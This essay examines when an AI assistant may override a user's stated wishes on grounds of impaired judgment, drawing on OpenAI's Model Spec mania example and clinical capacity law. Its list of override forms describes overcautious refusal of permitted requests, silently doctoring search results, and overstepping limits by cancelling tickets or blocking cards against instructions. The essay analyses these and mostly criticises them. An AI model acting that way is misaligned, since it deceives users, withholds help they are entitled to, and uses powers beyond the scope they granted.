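# When an AI System May Override a Person's Stated Preferences as Pathological

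## What it means for an assistant to override a preference

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and increasingly acts on them by searching, booking, paying and writing on a person's behalf. A person's stated preference is what they ask for, and it usually determines what the assistant should do, but illness can complicate this. Someone in a manic episode, a period of abnormally raised mood and energy in which judgment often suffers, may ask for things they would never want when well. An assistant overrides a preference when it declines, delays, alters or acts against such a request because the person's judgment seems impaired. Overrides range from withholding a search result to freezing a bank card, and an argument that justifies one may not justify the other.

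Clinicians and lawmakers faced this problem long before software developers did. Before setting aside a patient's choice, clinicians assess capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Mental health statutes authorize compulsory care, meaning detention or treatment despite a person's present refusal. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person with capacity writes down how they want to be treated in a later mental health crisis. A clinician can examine the patient and call the family, whereas an assistant often has only what the person has typed.

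### The flight to Iceland

OpenAI (2025) gives an example of this problem in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. A user reports feeling incredible after two nights without sleep and closer to universal truths, and asks for the cheapest direct flights to Iceland tomorrow to see the Northern Lights and "connect the final dots". In the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant cheers the user on and lists flights. In the compliant reply, the assistant lists no flights. It acknowledges the user's energy, says that they have slept very little and may be making a big decision on impulse, suggests rest, and encourages them to talk to a mental-health professional or a loved one.

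The bad reply both encourages the person's mood and provides the flights. There is no example that expresses the good reply's concern and then provides the flights, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI objects to the encouragement, the flights, or only the combination. The good reply is also odd in that the assistant doesn't search for flights and doesn't tell the person it has decided not to.

The example belongs to a section on self-harm, delusions and mania that has "root" authority, the highest level, so neither users nor outside developers can switch it off. Under that section the model should "attempt to recognize potential signs of delusions or mania". Shortly afterwards, in its guidance on mental health conversations, OpenAI instructs the model to avoid providing diagnoses. The two instructions are more or less compatible, because the assistant can notice signs and respond to them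 without naming a condition. The approved reply does this by mentioning sleep and impulsiveness, which the user can check, without mentioning mania. But the assistant is already acting on a suspicion of illness when it withholds the flights, and the user can't respond to a suspicion they never hear. If the assistant asked, a new parent who likes grand phrases could clear up the suspicion in one sentence.

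Such conversations are a tiny share of the total, but there are still very many of them. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder, a technology news site, calculated that this came to about 560,000 people a week, based on roughly 800 million users.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since. The December 2025 and August 2026 entries in its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the passage on mania. OpenAI announced a larger revision on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describing it as a reorganization around five underlying values. That revision may have kept, moved or dropped the Iceland exchange, so the exchange is best read as the company's position in October 2025.

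Two of the five core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec conflict in the flight case. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "human agency" means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, while "care" means attending to the circumstances of those affected. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice, but he quotes a passage that is relevant here. OpenAI now writes that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may raise consequences the person has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its forecast of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

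Read strictly, that counts against leaving out the flights, because the assistant is acting on a guess that the person, once rested, would stay home. But the passage's example is an angry email that the sender might regret, which is a case of ordinary haste. It is much less clear that the same restraint makes sense when the person's ability to reflect has itself failed.

### Forms of override, from the mildest up

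An assistant that doubts the Iceland request has more choices than to book or to refuse. In rough order of how much they take out of the person's hands:

1. It comments. It lists the flights and adds that two nights without sleep is a poor basis for a big trip.
2. It delays. It offers to run the search after the person has slept.
3. It refuses, openly.
4. It silently changes the answer. It reports that tomorrow's direct flights are full, or shows only next week's, and lets the person think the search was honest.
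5. It notifies a third party, such as a relative, a doctor or the emergency services.
6. It acts against an instruction. It cancels a ticket the person has bought, or blocks the card.

An assistant that comments on a person's preference but still gives the help they asked for has not overridden that preference. Commenting is on the list as the baseline, and because a comment can grow so long that it displaces the answer.

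*Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) shows how much commenting on a request differs from refusing it in practice. In March 2026, Lee sent scripted conversations to three commercial models, Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1. In each script, a distressed user who has just turned thirty and feels past their prime ends by asking for something that might make others respect them: a luxury item, a famous partner, or weight loss with appetite suppressants and perhaps cosmetic surgery. Each model received each script 100 times. All three nearly always commented on the request, and on average between 93 and 96 percent of replies told the user in some form that the thing they wanted would not fix the underlying trouble. The models differed in whether they helped. GPT endorsed the purchase or pursuit, or gave recommendations for it, in 274 of 300 sessions, and Grok did so in 296. Claude did so in none,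 and typically asked the user several questions instead.

The counts are weaker evidence than they appear because Lee ran the models at the setting that minimizes random variation. As a result, 300 sessions with one model are closer to three observations repeated many times than to observations of 300 different people. All three models now have successors. Still, two products responded with a comment and the third with a refusal to the same words from the same user.

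Delay is often gentle because it leaves the request open and lets the person return to it in a different state. For a flight that leaves tomorrow, however, a day's delay amounts to a refusal, so the ranking holds generally but not always.

The place of silent change above open refusal may seem wrong, since the person at least gets something. What they lose is the knowledge that anyone has overruled them. A person who meets a refusal can argue, explain, or try another service; a person with a doctored list of flights does none of these, because there seems to be nothing to argue with. OpenAI has a rule close to this point. When higher-level instructions materially change how the assistant should respond, it must not quietly apply them in a way that would mislead the user, unless they are explicitly marked as confidential. The worked example is homely: a developer has ordered metric units only,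 a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, and the assistant should admit that it can't answer in miles before it gives the kilometers. If candor matters for miles, it is hard to see why it should matter less for a judgment about someone's mind. The confidentiality exception is a real hole, all the same. (Companies can also change the answer one level up, by silently routing a conversation to a different model.)

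Notifying a third party takes away the person's control over who knows, and it may start a process, possibly including compulsory care, that the person can't stop by closing the app. In the approved replies about suicide and delusions, OpenAI's assistant urges the person to contact a helpline, a clinician or someone they trust, but doesn't contact anyone itself.

Acting against an instruction differs in kind from the forms above it on the list, because the assistant uses powers the person lent it for another purpose. In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for this sort of agent. It compared the assistant to a consultant with an agreed scope of work, who may take only the actions the client has explicitly or implicitly permitted, and asked it to prefer reversible steps. Canceling a ticket against the owner's wishes falls outside any scope the owner is likely to have agreed to. The order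 of the last two forms can still reverse, since canceling a refundable ticket does less lasting damage than a call that brings police to the door.

### Whether a refusal interferes with anyone

One could argue that the list conflates declining to help someone with preventing them from acting. A travel agent who turns away a customer hoping to fly to Iceland doesn't stop them from going, because airlines sell seats on their own websites. Likewise, an assistant that declines to search for flights leaves the person as free as they were before they asked. On this view, declining needs no more justification than a shopkeeper's decision not to stock something.

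This point has considerable merit, since a determined person using a plain chat window can find the missing flights elsewhere in about a minute. But to the extent that the refusal doesn't interfere, it also does little to protect the person. Anyone who defends the Iceland reply because the person can go elsewhere has to accept that they may well do so.

An assistant may need to justify its conduct even when it doesn't interfere with a person's choices. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that refusing to help can be paternalistic. In her example, a man won't help a friend build shelves because he thinks she relies on other people too much. He restricts none of her options, but he substitutes his judgment for hers on a matter that is hers to judge, and she could reasonably resent it. If Shiffrin is right, an assistant that withholds flights for the person's own good needs a reason,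 though a weaker one than it would need to cancel the ticket.

In some settings the objection fails completely. Suppose the assistant controls the person's accounts, including the airline login and payment card, and the person has arranged for bookings to go through it. If the assistant declines to make a booking, it blocks the person, much as a bank that won't release a customer's own money is blocking the customer rather than just turning away business.

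The objection that users can go elsewhere also fails where no alternative exists. A person with a disability may depend on one voice assistant for everything they do online, and an employer may permit only a single system. In Lee's experiment, conducted in the spring of 2026, a user whom Claude turned down could have got help from GPT or Grok, but that option would disappear if every large developer trained the same refusal. OpenAI expects AI to become a foundational technology, "analogous to basic internet infrastructure", and gives this as its reason for imposing few root-level rules. The comparison is apt, and it makes the remaining rules harder to defend on the grounds that users can go elsewhere, because people cut off from basic infrastructure rarely have a practical substitute.

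The objection also fails when the assistant conceals its refusal, because a person who believes the direct flights are full has no reason to look elsewhere. The Iceland reply comes uncomfortably close to this. It contains nothing false, and anyone paying attention can see that it lists no flights, but a person who has been awake for two nights may not notice.

### Soft and hard paternalism

If an override interferes, or at least needs a reason, we still have to decide which reasons are good enough. The usual starting point is an example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which an officer sees a man about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and has no time to warn him. Mill held that the officer may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. Where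 harm was possible but not certain, Mill allowed only a warning. He made exceptions for children, for the delirious, and for anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty", which seems to describe the Iceland traveler.

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg used cases like this to draw the standard distinction between soft and hard paternalism, most fully in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism interferes with a person's choice for their own good only when the choice is not sufficiently voluntary or informed, while hard paternalism interferes even when it is both. Feinberg defended soft paternalism as a basis for law and rejected hard paternalism. He also allowed temporary interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary, which matters a great deal for an assistant that knows so little about the person it is talking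 to.

Once Mill's man learns the fact he lacked, the officer should let go of his arm, but the traveler already has the relevant facts. They know where Iceland is, they will see what the flight costs, and they volunteered that they haven't slept. They may lack the ability to weigh these facts, and a warning may not supply it. So soft paternalism can justify more than a comment when the problem is illness. The same reasoning is easy to abuse, because people can describe almost any choice they dislike as not really free. Feinberg's provision for temporary interference gives good support to a question or a short delay, but much weaker support to a refusal in which the assistant never tries to find out whether the choice is free.

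In Lee's script, by contrast, the user shopping for a luxury handbag is unhappy, but nothing suggests that they can't decide what to buy. Withholding the recommendations for their own good is hard paternalism, unless distress alone makes a choice insufficiently voluntary, and that standard would cover much of ordinary shopping.

Many refusals are not paternalistic. An assistant that won't help someone build a bomb is protecting other people, whether or not the bomb-maker is of sound mind. A refusal may also protect the company that runs the assistant. OpenAI's goals, for example, include maintaining its "license to operate" by avoiding legal and reputational harm. One way to tell these grounds from paternalism is to ask whether the assistant would still refuse if the person were plainly well. It would still refuse to help build the bomb, but it would book the flights for the rested traveler.

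A refusal can have mixed motives, and one that mainly protects the company may be worded as concern for the person. The motive matters in practice because a person can answer doubts about their judgment by showing that it is sound, but that proof won't change a refusal made to avoid lawsuits.

Soft paternalism appeals to a company whose users hold many different beliefs. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. A soft paternalist seems to avoid this by claiming only that the person isn't in a state to choose, not that they have chosen badly. But it is hard to say how far anyone can judge a person's state without relying on a judgment of their choice.

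### Three more cases

The Iceland request comes from a short episode and concerns a single purchase. Three other cases change those terms.

A person who has lived with anorexia for many years asks the assistant for help eating less. They are calm, can recite the medical risks accurately, and say that being thin matters more to them than a long life.

A user who believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts wants an assistant that will agree with them, and isn't asking it to help buy or plan anything.

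Last month, a gambler asked the assistant to refuse any request for help with betting. Tonight the gambler wants the odds on a football match and says the old instruction no longer applies.

Delay made sense for the traveler because a few nights' sleep might change the request, but the person with anorexia is not in a brief episode that will pass. OpenAI's nearest example is a user who hates being fat and asks how to starve without anyone noticing. In the approved reply, the assistant treats the feelings as valid, says starvation is neither healthy nor sustainable, and offers to suggest other ways forward. That seems right for a frightened nineteen-year-old in the first month of dieting, but it offers little to someone who has heard it for twenty years.

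Under OpenAI's rules, whether the assistant should agree with the believer depends on the user's state of mind as well as on honesty. The rules treat truthfulness and objectivity as a default that a user can change by explicit instruction, and they expressly allow for a user who wants "a different factual stance". The root-level section on delusions removes that freedom where agreement would affirm or escalate an ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. A novelist and a patient could therefore type the same instruction and get different treatment because of the assistant's estimate of their state of mind. In the approved reply to a user with the same belief as the believer, the assistant says that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences and asks whether the newscasters ever failed to mention what the user was thinking.

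The gambler is the only one of the four who asked for the override. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) distinguish consented guidance, in which users authorize a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals. Last month's instruction is a very clear case of consent. It is a precommitment, a step by which a person restricts their own later choices, similar to a self-binding directive in psychiatry. But the gambler has now withdrawn it, or tried to, and an assistant that follows the old instruction does so over the gambler's present objection. Under the October 2025 Model Spec's general rule for conflicting instructions, the later of two instructions at the same level of authority takes precedence. On that rule alone, the assistant should give the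 gambler the odds.

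## How decision-making capacity is assessed

Before asking which of the gambler's two instructions is newer, a clinician would ask whether the gambler has the capacity to make this decision tonight. Psychiatrists and judges have developed methods for assessing capacity over decades, and these methods focus much more on how a person decides than on what they choose.

### Four abilities

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out the usual criteria in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). A patient must be able to understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to their own situation, reason with it, and express a choice. The field's standard example is amputation. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) opens with a 75-year-old diabetic woman who has a gangrenous ulcer on her foot.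 A patient making a decision about such a foot may lack any of the four abilities.

A patient lacks understanding if they hear a plain explanation of an operation several times and still think the surgeon is offering to clean the wound. A patient lacks appreciation if they can follow the facts but can't accept that the facts apply to them. In 1978 a Tennessee court considered the case of Mary Northern, aged 72, who was lucid on most subjects but insisted that her gangrenous feet were black with soot or dirt. Reasoning is missing when a patient says that survival matters most and agrees that the operation offers the best chance of it, but refuses the operation and can't give even a poor explanation of how these statements fit together. A patient is unable to express a choice if they consent at nine, refuse at ten and consent again at noon, leaving the surgeon without an answer to act on. According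 to MDedge, a medical news site, this ability includes keeping to a choice long enough for treatment to begin. Patients who can't speak can express a choice in other ways, such as blinking.

None of the four abilities concerns what the patient values, which some critics think a serious gap in illnesses like anorexia.

Appelbaum and Grisso also say the examiner must inform patients properly and let them show their best functioning. If a doctor wakes a patient at six in the morning and talks in jargon, the patient's answers will reflect those conditions more than their capacity to decide.

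### The test in the Mental Capacity Act

Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, sets out a similar list. People aged 16 or over are presumed to have capacity until someone establishes that they lack it. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. Those steps can be as simple as using shorter sentences, showing a picture, or trying another time of day. An assessor may not conclude that people lack capacity merely because their decision is unwise, though a wildly uncharacteristic choice can be a reason to look more closely. *Undisclosed probing into decision-making capacity* (Talukdar, 2021) explains that the last two principles apply only after a finding of incapacity. Whoever then acts for the person must act in the person's best interests and consider less restrictive ways of doing so.

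Under section 2, a person lacks capacity on a matter if, when the decision has to be made, they can't make it "because of an impairment" or disturbance in the way their mind or brain works. The impairment may be temporary. An assessor can't establish incapacity merely from someone's age or appearance, or from a condition or behavior that could lead to unjustified assumptions. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning that incapacity must be more likely than not.

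Under section 3, *Inability to make decisions*, people are unable to decide if they can't understand the relevant information, can't retain it, can't use or weigh it in making the decision, or can't communicate the decision by any means. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of choosing either way and of not choosing, and retaining it for a short time is enough. The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) describe this as a "functional" test of the decision-making process. Section 3 doesn't list appreciation separately, so English courts deal with cases like Mary Northern's under understanding or weighing.

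Under section 2, a person lacks capacity only if they can't make the decision because of an impairment of the mind or brain. Someone who can't decide because a domineering relative is pressuring them doesn't lack capacity under the Act, although the High Court has other powers to protect them. Someone with a severe illness who can do everything in section 3 has capacity. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the UK Supreme Court said that an assessor should first ask whether the person can make the decision, and consider illness only if they can't. Talukdar adds that the assessor doesn't need a formal medical diagnosis, but must be satisfied that the condition directly causes the inability.

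*A Value-Neutral Understanding of Capacity*, a book chapter on the Act, compares the effect of finding that someone lacks capacity to a cliff edge. People who have capacity may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent", even if they will die. The exception is when mental health law applies, which it can even to people who have capacity. Once people are found to lack capacity, someone else decides what is best for them.

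### Two men with schizophrenia

The best-known English case on capacity, Re C, came before the Act and shaped it. C, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia, had spent about thirty years in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. According to The Independent's *Law Report*, in September 1993 doctors found gangrene in his right foot and thought he would die unless a surgeon amputated the leg below the knee. C refused the amputation. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Re C*, he also believed he ran an international medical practice.

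Mr Justice Thorpe asked whether C had taken in and retained the information about the treatment, believed it, and weighed it to reach a choice. He found that C had done all of this, "in his own way", and forbade the hospital to amputate, then or later, without C's written consent. C's delusion that he was a distinguished doctor was serious, but it didn't stop him from understanding that his surgeons thought he might die. The principle has lasted, although the judge was under less pressure than the bare facts suggest, since milder treatment had already averted the immediate danger by the time of the hearing.

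In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), the court reached the opposite finding about a man with the same diagnosis who faced nearly the same operation. Mr B was 73 and had a severely infected foot, and his doctors expected him to die, possibly within days, unless they amputated it. He had long heard the voices of angels and of the Virgin Mary. Law & Religion UK's *Can a patient who lacks capacity refuse medical treatment?* (2015) reports that his schizophrenia deprived him of the capacity to make this decision. The judge still refused to authorize the amputation, largely out of regard for Mr B's own wishes and feelings. A patient who lacks capacity loses the final say, but doctors can't impose a treatment on that ground alone.

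### How many patients have impaired abilities

The best-known attempt to measure the abilities underlying decision-making capacity is the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, compared hospital patients with schizophrenia, major depression or angina (chest pain from heart disease) in three American cities. They matched each patient with a person in the community of similar age, sex, race, education and occupation who had none of these illnesses.

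Researchers used three instruments to measure the four abilities. To test understanding, they described a disorder and its treatments and asked participants to explain them back. To test appreciation, they asked patients whether they had the symptoms in their records and whether treatment might help, and challenged flat denials with hypothetical questions. To test reasoning, they asked participants to advise an imaginary patient choosing between treatments, explain their advice, and then solve short problems in logic and probability. One item in the reasoning instrument tested whether participants could state a choice at all, and only about 5 percent couldn't.

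| Group | Understanding | Appreciation | Reasoning | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia (75 people) | 28% | 23% | 24% | 52% |
| Depression (92) | 5% | 12% | 8% | 24% |
| Angina (82) | 7% | 2% | 0% | 12% |
| Community (249) | 2% | not tested | 2% | 4% |

*Share of each group with impaired scores.*

About three-quarters of the patients with schizophrenia performed adequately on any single measure, but different patients failed different measures, so about half failed at least one. In *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, which draws on the same groups, Grisso and Appelbaum conclude that the choice of legal standard changes who counts as impaired as well as how many. The data didn't support earlier writers' suggestion that the standards can be ranked from lenient to strict.

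"Impaired" here means an unusually low score. Grisso and Appelbaum set the cut-offs for understanding and reasoning so that fewer than 5 percent of any community group would fall below them, and they warn against reading the results as findings of legal incapacity. Impairment is probably more common in hospitals than the figures suggest, because doctors kept some of the most disturbed patients out of the study. The study also had no group of patients admitted for mania, the group most relevant to the Iceland traveler.

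Grisso and Appelbaum also provide some evidence for the duty to support. When researchers explained the treatment again one piece at a time, the average understanding score of patients with schizophrenia rose from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 10. The community group improved as well, so people may simply understand more when they hear information a second time and in smaller parts.

Later research suggests that decision-making capacity depends heavily on a patient's current state. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* (2020) includes a review in which inpatients with schizophrenia typically scored 1.17 standard deviations below comparison groups on the MacArthur scales, while outpatients whose condition was stable typically scored 0.53 below. The studies behind these figures differ too much for a precise comparison.

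### The MacCAT-T interview

The research instruments were too long to use on a hospital ward, and parts of them were about hypothetical patients. Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi therefore developed a shorter clinical interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, which they described in *The MacCAT-T* (1997). The clinician explains the patient's own condition, the recommended treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, and checks that the patient can put each part in their own words. The clinician also asks whether the patient doubts that any of it applies to them, what they choose, and how they reached that choice.

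Each answer earns 2 points if adequate, 1 if partial and 0 if inadequate. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* lists the maximum scores as 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. The manual has no overall score or pass mark, so the clinician must judge whether a weak result in one area is bad enough to matter for this decision.

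Trained raters agree closely on the scores. In the original test, three raters scored 20 patients and 20 people from the community. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.99 for understanding, 0.97 for expressing a choice, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation, according to the University of Western Ontario's *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly*. In *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, psychiatrists who jointly interviewed patients in a secure hospital agreed about as well. Without a structure, agreement can be much lower. MDedge cites an experiment in which five physicians watched videotaped capacity assessments and agreed no more often than chance.

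The high figures slightly overstate how well assessors agree. Raters who sit through the same interview hear the same answers, but two doctors who see a patient on different days may not. Raters can also agree that an answer deserves 1 point out of 2 without agreeing that the patient lacks capacity.

### One decision at one time

Capacity is assessed for a particular decision because different decisions require different abilities. A person may be unable to compare two kinds of chemotherapy but still able to say which daughter should speak to the doctors. Baruth and Lapid (2017), in *Influence of Psychiatric Symptoms on Decisional Capacity in Treatment Refusal*, note that a diagnosis such as schizophrenia or depression is not enough to determine capacity for any decision, and that most psychiatric patients retain capacity.

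An assessment of capacity applies to a particular time because a person's decision-making abilities can come and go. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, explains that people may lose capacity permanently or only for a short while. The causes needn't be psychiatric. The Independent's *Law Report* on Re T, a 1992 Court of Appeal case, lists confusion, shock, fatigue, pain and drugs among the temporary factors that can deprive an adult of capacity.

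When capacity fluctuates, an assessor should usually wait if the decision can wait. Baruth and Lapid recommend treating reversible causes, such as mania, and then reassessing the patient. If the decision can't wait, someone has to make it in the person's best interests, and the Act requires them to consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity. There is a good case for deciding only what is urgent. Findings also go out of date, so a doctor who found a patient incapable on Monday can't rely on that on Friday. An assistant that stored "lacks capacity" in its long-term memory of a user would contradict the Act's definition.

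### Who gets questioned, and what it costs

Doctors mostly question a patient's decision-making capacity when the patient refuses care, though in principle assessors should be as ready to question it when the patient agrees. Mirza, Angelova and colleagues (2025), in *Weaponized beneficence*, reviewed two years of requests for capacity assessments at a New York City health center. More than 90 percent of the 122 requests came after a patient had declined part of the recommended care. Patients judged incapable had more than four times the odds of completing the treatment as those judged capable.

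Mirza and colleagues suspect that doctors often call for an assessment in order to get their way, which may be right, but their data don't establish it. Conscientious doctors would also ask more questions after a refusal, because it carries risks that agreement usually doesn't. A finding of incapacity allows doctors to go ahead with treatment, which partly explains the higher odds of treatment. The sample is also small, with 122 requests at one center.

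The neglect of patients who agree to treatment is easier to demonstrate. Grisso and Appelbaum cite a large study in which about 7 percent of psychiatric inpatients refused treatment. A far larger share of their own patients with schizophrenia had impaired decision-making abilities, so most impaired patients were agreeing to treatment, and nobody had much reason to check their capacity. An AI assistant could easily repeat this pattern by questioning the user who wants to fly to Iceland but helping the same user, in the same state, write a sensible-sounding resignation letter.

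Assessment can also do harm, so assessing more people isn't obviously the remedy. In *Capacity Reconceptualized* (2024), Mirza and Appel argue that doctors should treat it as a medical intervention with side effects. When a stranger from psychiatry questions a patient's mental capacity, the patient may feel humiliated, trust the team less, and agree to the next proposal just to avoid another interview. Patients can't really decline, either, because someone who won't take part hasn't expressed a reasoned choice and so fails by default. Mirza and Appel recommend that doctors try ordinary conversation before a formal assessment, and skip the assessment if its result wouldn't change what they do.

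Talukdar argues that testing a patient's decision-making through conversation without telling them invades their privacy, even if they pass, and that a psychiatric diagnosis alone doesn't justify doing so. But he would let professionals withhold the explanation in some cases, with safeguards, because announcing the test can disrupt the conversation. An assistant that slips capacity questions into friendly chat faces the same conflict between protecting privacy and preserving the conversation.

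### The Iceland request, question by question

The Act has no provisions on software, but it makes a good checklist for the sleepless traveler who wants to fly tomorrow.

The assistant needs to be clear about which decision is in question. The user has asked it to search for fares, which commits them to nothing, whereas buying a ticket has consequences. A person could be unfit to decide whether to spend the rent on a trip but still able to ask what the trip would cost. If an assistant can only search, assessing the user's capacity to buy means judging a step they haven't asked it to take. An assistant that holds the payment card faces the purchase decision when it is about to pay.

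The assistant should presume capacity unless it has reason to doubt it. The person's sleeplessness and talk of universal truths are reasons to ask about capacity. The wish to leave tomorrow is a weaker reason, because people do book impulsive trips and section 1 protects unwise decisions.

Before it doubts the user's understanding, the assistant should give them the full price of the trip, the refund terms and the cloud forecast. It could also look for a refundable fare. It might then ask, "What will the whole trip cost you, and what happens to your week if you go?" A rough answer is enough to show understanding, such as "About six hundred dollars, I'm back on Sunday, and my boss knows." The assistant should not judge understanding by spelling or enthusiasm. Retaining the information is easier for the user than for a patient at a bedside, because the conversation stays on the screen.

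Mania is most likely to impair the ability to use and weigh information. People in a manic episode can often recite the risks fluently while giving them no weight, so a fluent answer to the earlier question proves little. A better question is "What would make you decide not to go?" Suppose the forecast shows cloud all week, or it is June, when Icelandic nights are too light for the Northern Lights. A user who says they would wait is weighing the facts. If the user replies that the sky will clear when they land, it begins to look as though no fact about the trip could count against it.

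To assess appreciation, the assistant could also ask whether the user has gone without sleep and felt like this before, and how it ended. Answering "Badly, so my sister is coming with me" would suggest very good appreciation, while "I don't need sleep anymore" would suggest poor appreciation.

Re C offers only limited support for the traveler's capacity, because C's belief in his medical career was separate from his decision about his foot, whereas the traveler's belief about the final dots is the whole purpose of the trip. Still, pilgrims travel for reasons that no outsider can check, and having a strange purpose doesn't make someone unable to decide. The assistant needs to know whether anything besides the belief can still matter to the traveler, such as the money or the weather.

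Communicating the choice presents no problem, unless the destination changes every few messages.

Even if the answers are poor, the assistant would have to think it more likely than not that a disturbance of the mind or brain explains them. It wouldn't need to name an illness, and under Re T two sleepless nights might be enough, even without mania. But people also give poor answers because they are joking, annoyed, or writing in their third language.

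Lack of sleep and elation are relevant only to this causal question. A nurse coming off two night shifts, or a student who has just handed in a dissertation, may be exhausted, elated and fully able to weigh the price of a flight against their bank balance. In the reply that OpenAI approves, the assistant sees signs of disturbance and leaves out the flights without asking any of the questions in between, so it hasn't established incapacity by the Act's standard. The user may still lack capacity, and a psychiatrist in the room might recognise that within five minutes.

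Unlike a chatbot, the psychiatrist could hear the patient's racing speech, watch the patient pace, and telephone the sister. The agreement figures for the MacCAT-T come from trained human interviewers, so they don't show how well a chatbot would score typed replies. It is also unclear how much OpenAI wants its assistant to question users. Its guidance on illicit requests bars the assistant from deciding whether to comply by asking users about their intent. Its mental health guidance contains no such ban and encourages the assistant to help users explore what they are experiencing, which could allow a question about sleep.

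Mirza and Appel advise assessing capacity only when the result could change what happens next, which fits this case well. If the assistant can only search, and the user can find the fares elsewhere in a minute, it might list the flights and add one friendly question. If it is about to charge the card, several questions are worth the annoyance, and the answers may have to be better as the possible loss grows. Some users will reply, "Just give me the flights." In a hospital, declining to take part can count as failing the assessment, but an assistant should be very slow to draw that conclusion, because many mentally healthy people are impatient with chatbots.

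## What makes a preference disordered

The person with anorexia would answer the assistant's questions better than the traveler. They know what starvation does to a heart, accept that it is happening to theirs, and can explain how they weighed it. But they value thinness above a long life, and illness may have given them that value. An assessor who checks understanding and reasoning takes the patient's values as given, and so never examines this one.

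### Patients who pass the test

The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues met this problem in clinical practice. For *Competence to Make Treatment Decisions in Anorexia Nervosa* (2006), they interviewed ten girls and young women with the illness and gave them the MacCAT-T, a test of competence to make treatment decisions. According to *But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on the study, nobody had used the test with anorexia patients before, and the researchers added open-ended interviews because they suspected the test might not work.

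The patients with anorexia did well on the test. Grisso and Appelbaum noted in *Appreciating anorexia* (2006) that they generally understood the illness and its possible consequences, reasoned well, and didn't deny that they were ill. In the interviews, though, one patient called being thin "the most important thing in my life", well ahead of her relationships. Tan's group called such priorities pathological values, meaning values that stem from the disorder and may undermine a choice even when the person understands and reasons well. According to an essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics center, the group considers these values pathological because people rarely value thinness this intensely unless they have the disorder, and those who have it didn't do so before it began.

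Ten interviews can show that such patients exist but not how common they are. Opinions on capacity in anorexia also depend heavily on who is judging. According to *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*, a study by Elzakkers and colleagues found full capacity in 46 of 70 women with anorexia. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, surveyed 223 physicians in Japan, Britain and the United States. Between 23 and 35 percent, depending on the country, thought these patients lack capacity, and those physicians put more weight on pathological values than the others did.

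Courts have been far stricter. In *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (2025), the philosopher Joe Gough cites the legal scholar Boyle's 2019 argument that no recorded case had found a patient with anorexia capable of refusing treatment. This is partly because only the gravest refusals reach a judge, but if no patient with anorexia passes, courts seem to be testing for the diagnosis rather than assessing each person's capacity. An observer at one English hearing, quoted in Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024), had the same suspicion after hearing psychiatrists struggle to say why an eloquent patient called Pam lacked capacity. The article answers that anorexia can take over a person's thinking about food and weight while leaving much of their other thinking unaffected.

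Some clinicians think the usual criteria already cover these patients. *First, do no harm* argues that many of them can list the risks but don't see that the risks apply to them, which is a failure of appreciation. That is surely true of some, but it doesn't apply to a person who fully expects to die early and accepts it.

### Content and cause

On the most direct account, whether a preference is disordered depends only on its content. It is disordered if the person wants something harmful or grossly abnormal. An assistant could apply this test to a typed request while knowing nothing else about the user, and the test gives the expected answer when someone wants to starve. But it also classifies the preferences of hunger strikers and people who give a kidney to a stranger as disordered.

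*The ability to value* (Harcarik, Kim and Millum, 2024) discusses a harder example, a patient whose request sounds mad because he or she wants a surgeon to remove a healthy limb that feels alien. The patient has compared a future of constant distress with one without the limb, and amputation has brought some such people relief. Judging preferences by their content also has a bad history, since some nineteenth-century doctors classed enslaved people's desire to escape as an illness.

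The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins has proposed a narrower version, which Harcarik and colleagues also describe. An assessor may discount a choice only if there is good evidence that the person is making a serious mistake about their own good and has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Under this version, the kidney donor's choice would stand. But the assessor still has to decide what a good life contains, so this comes close to hard paternalism, limited to people with such a condition.

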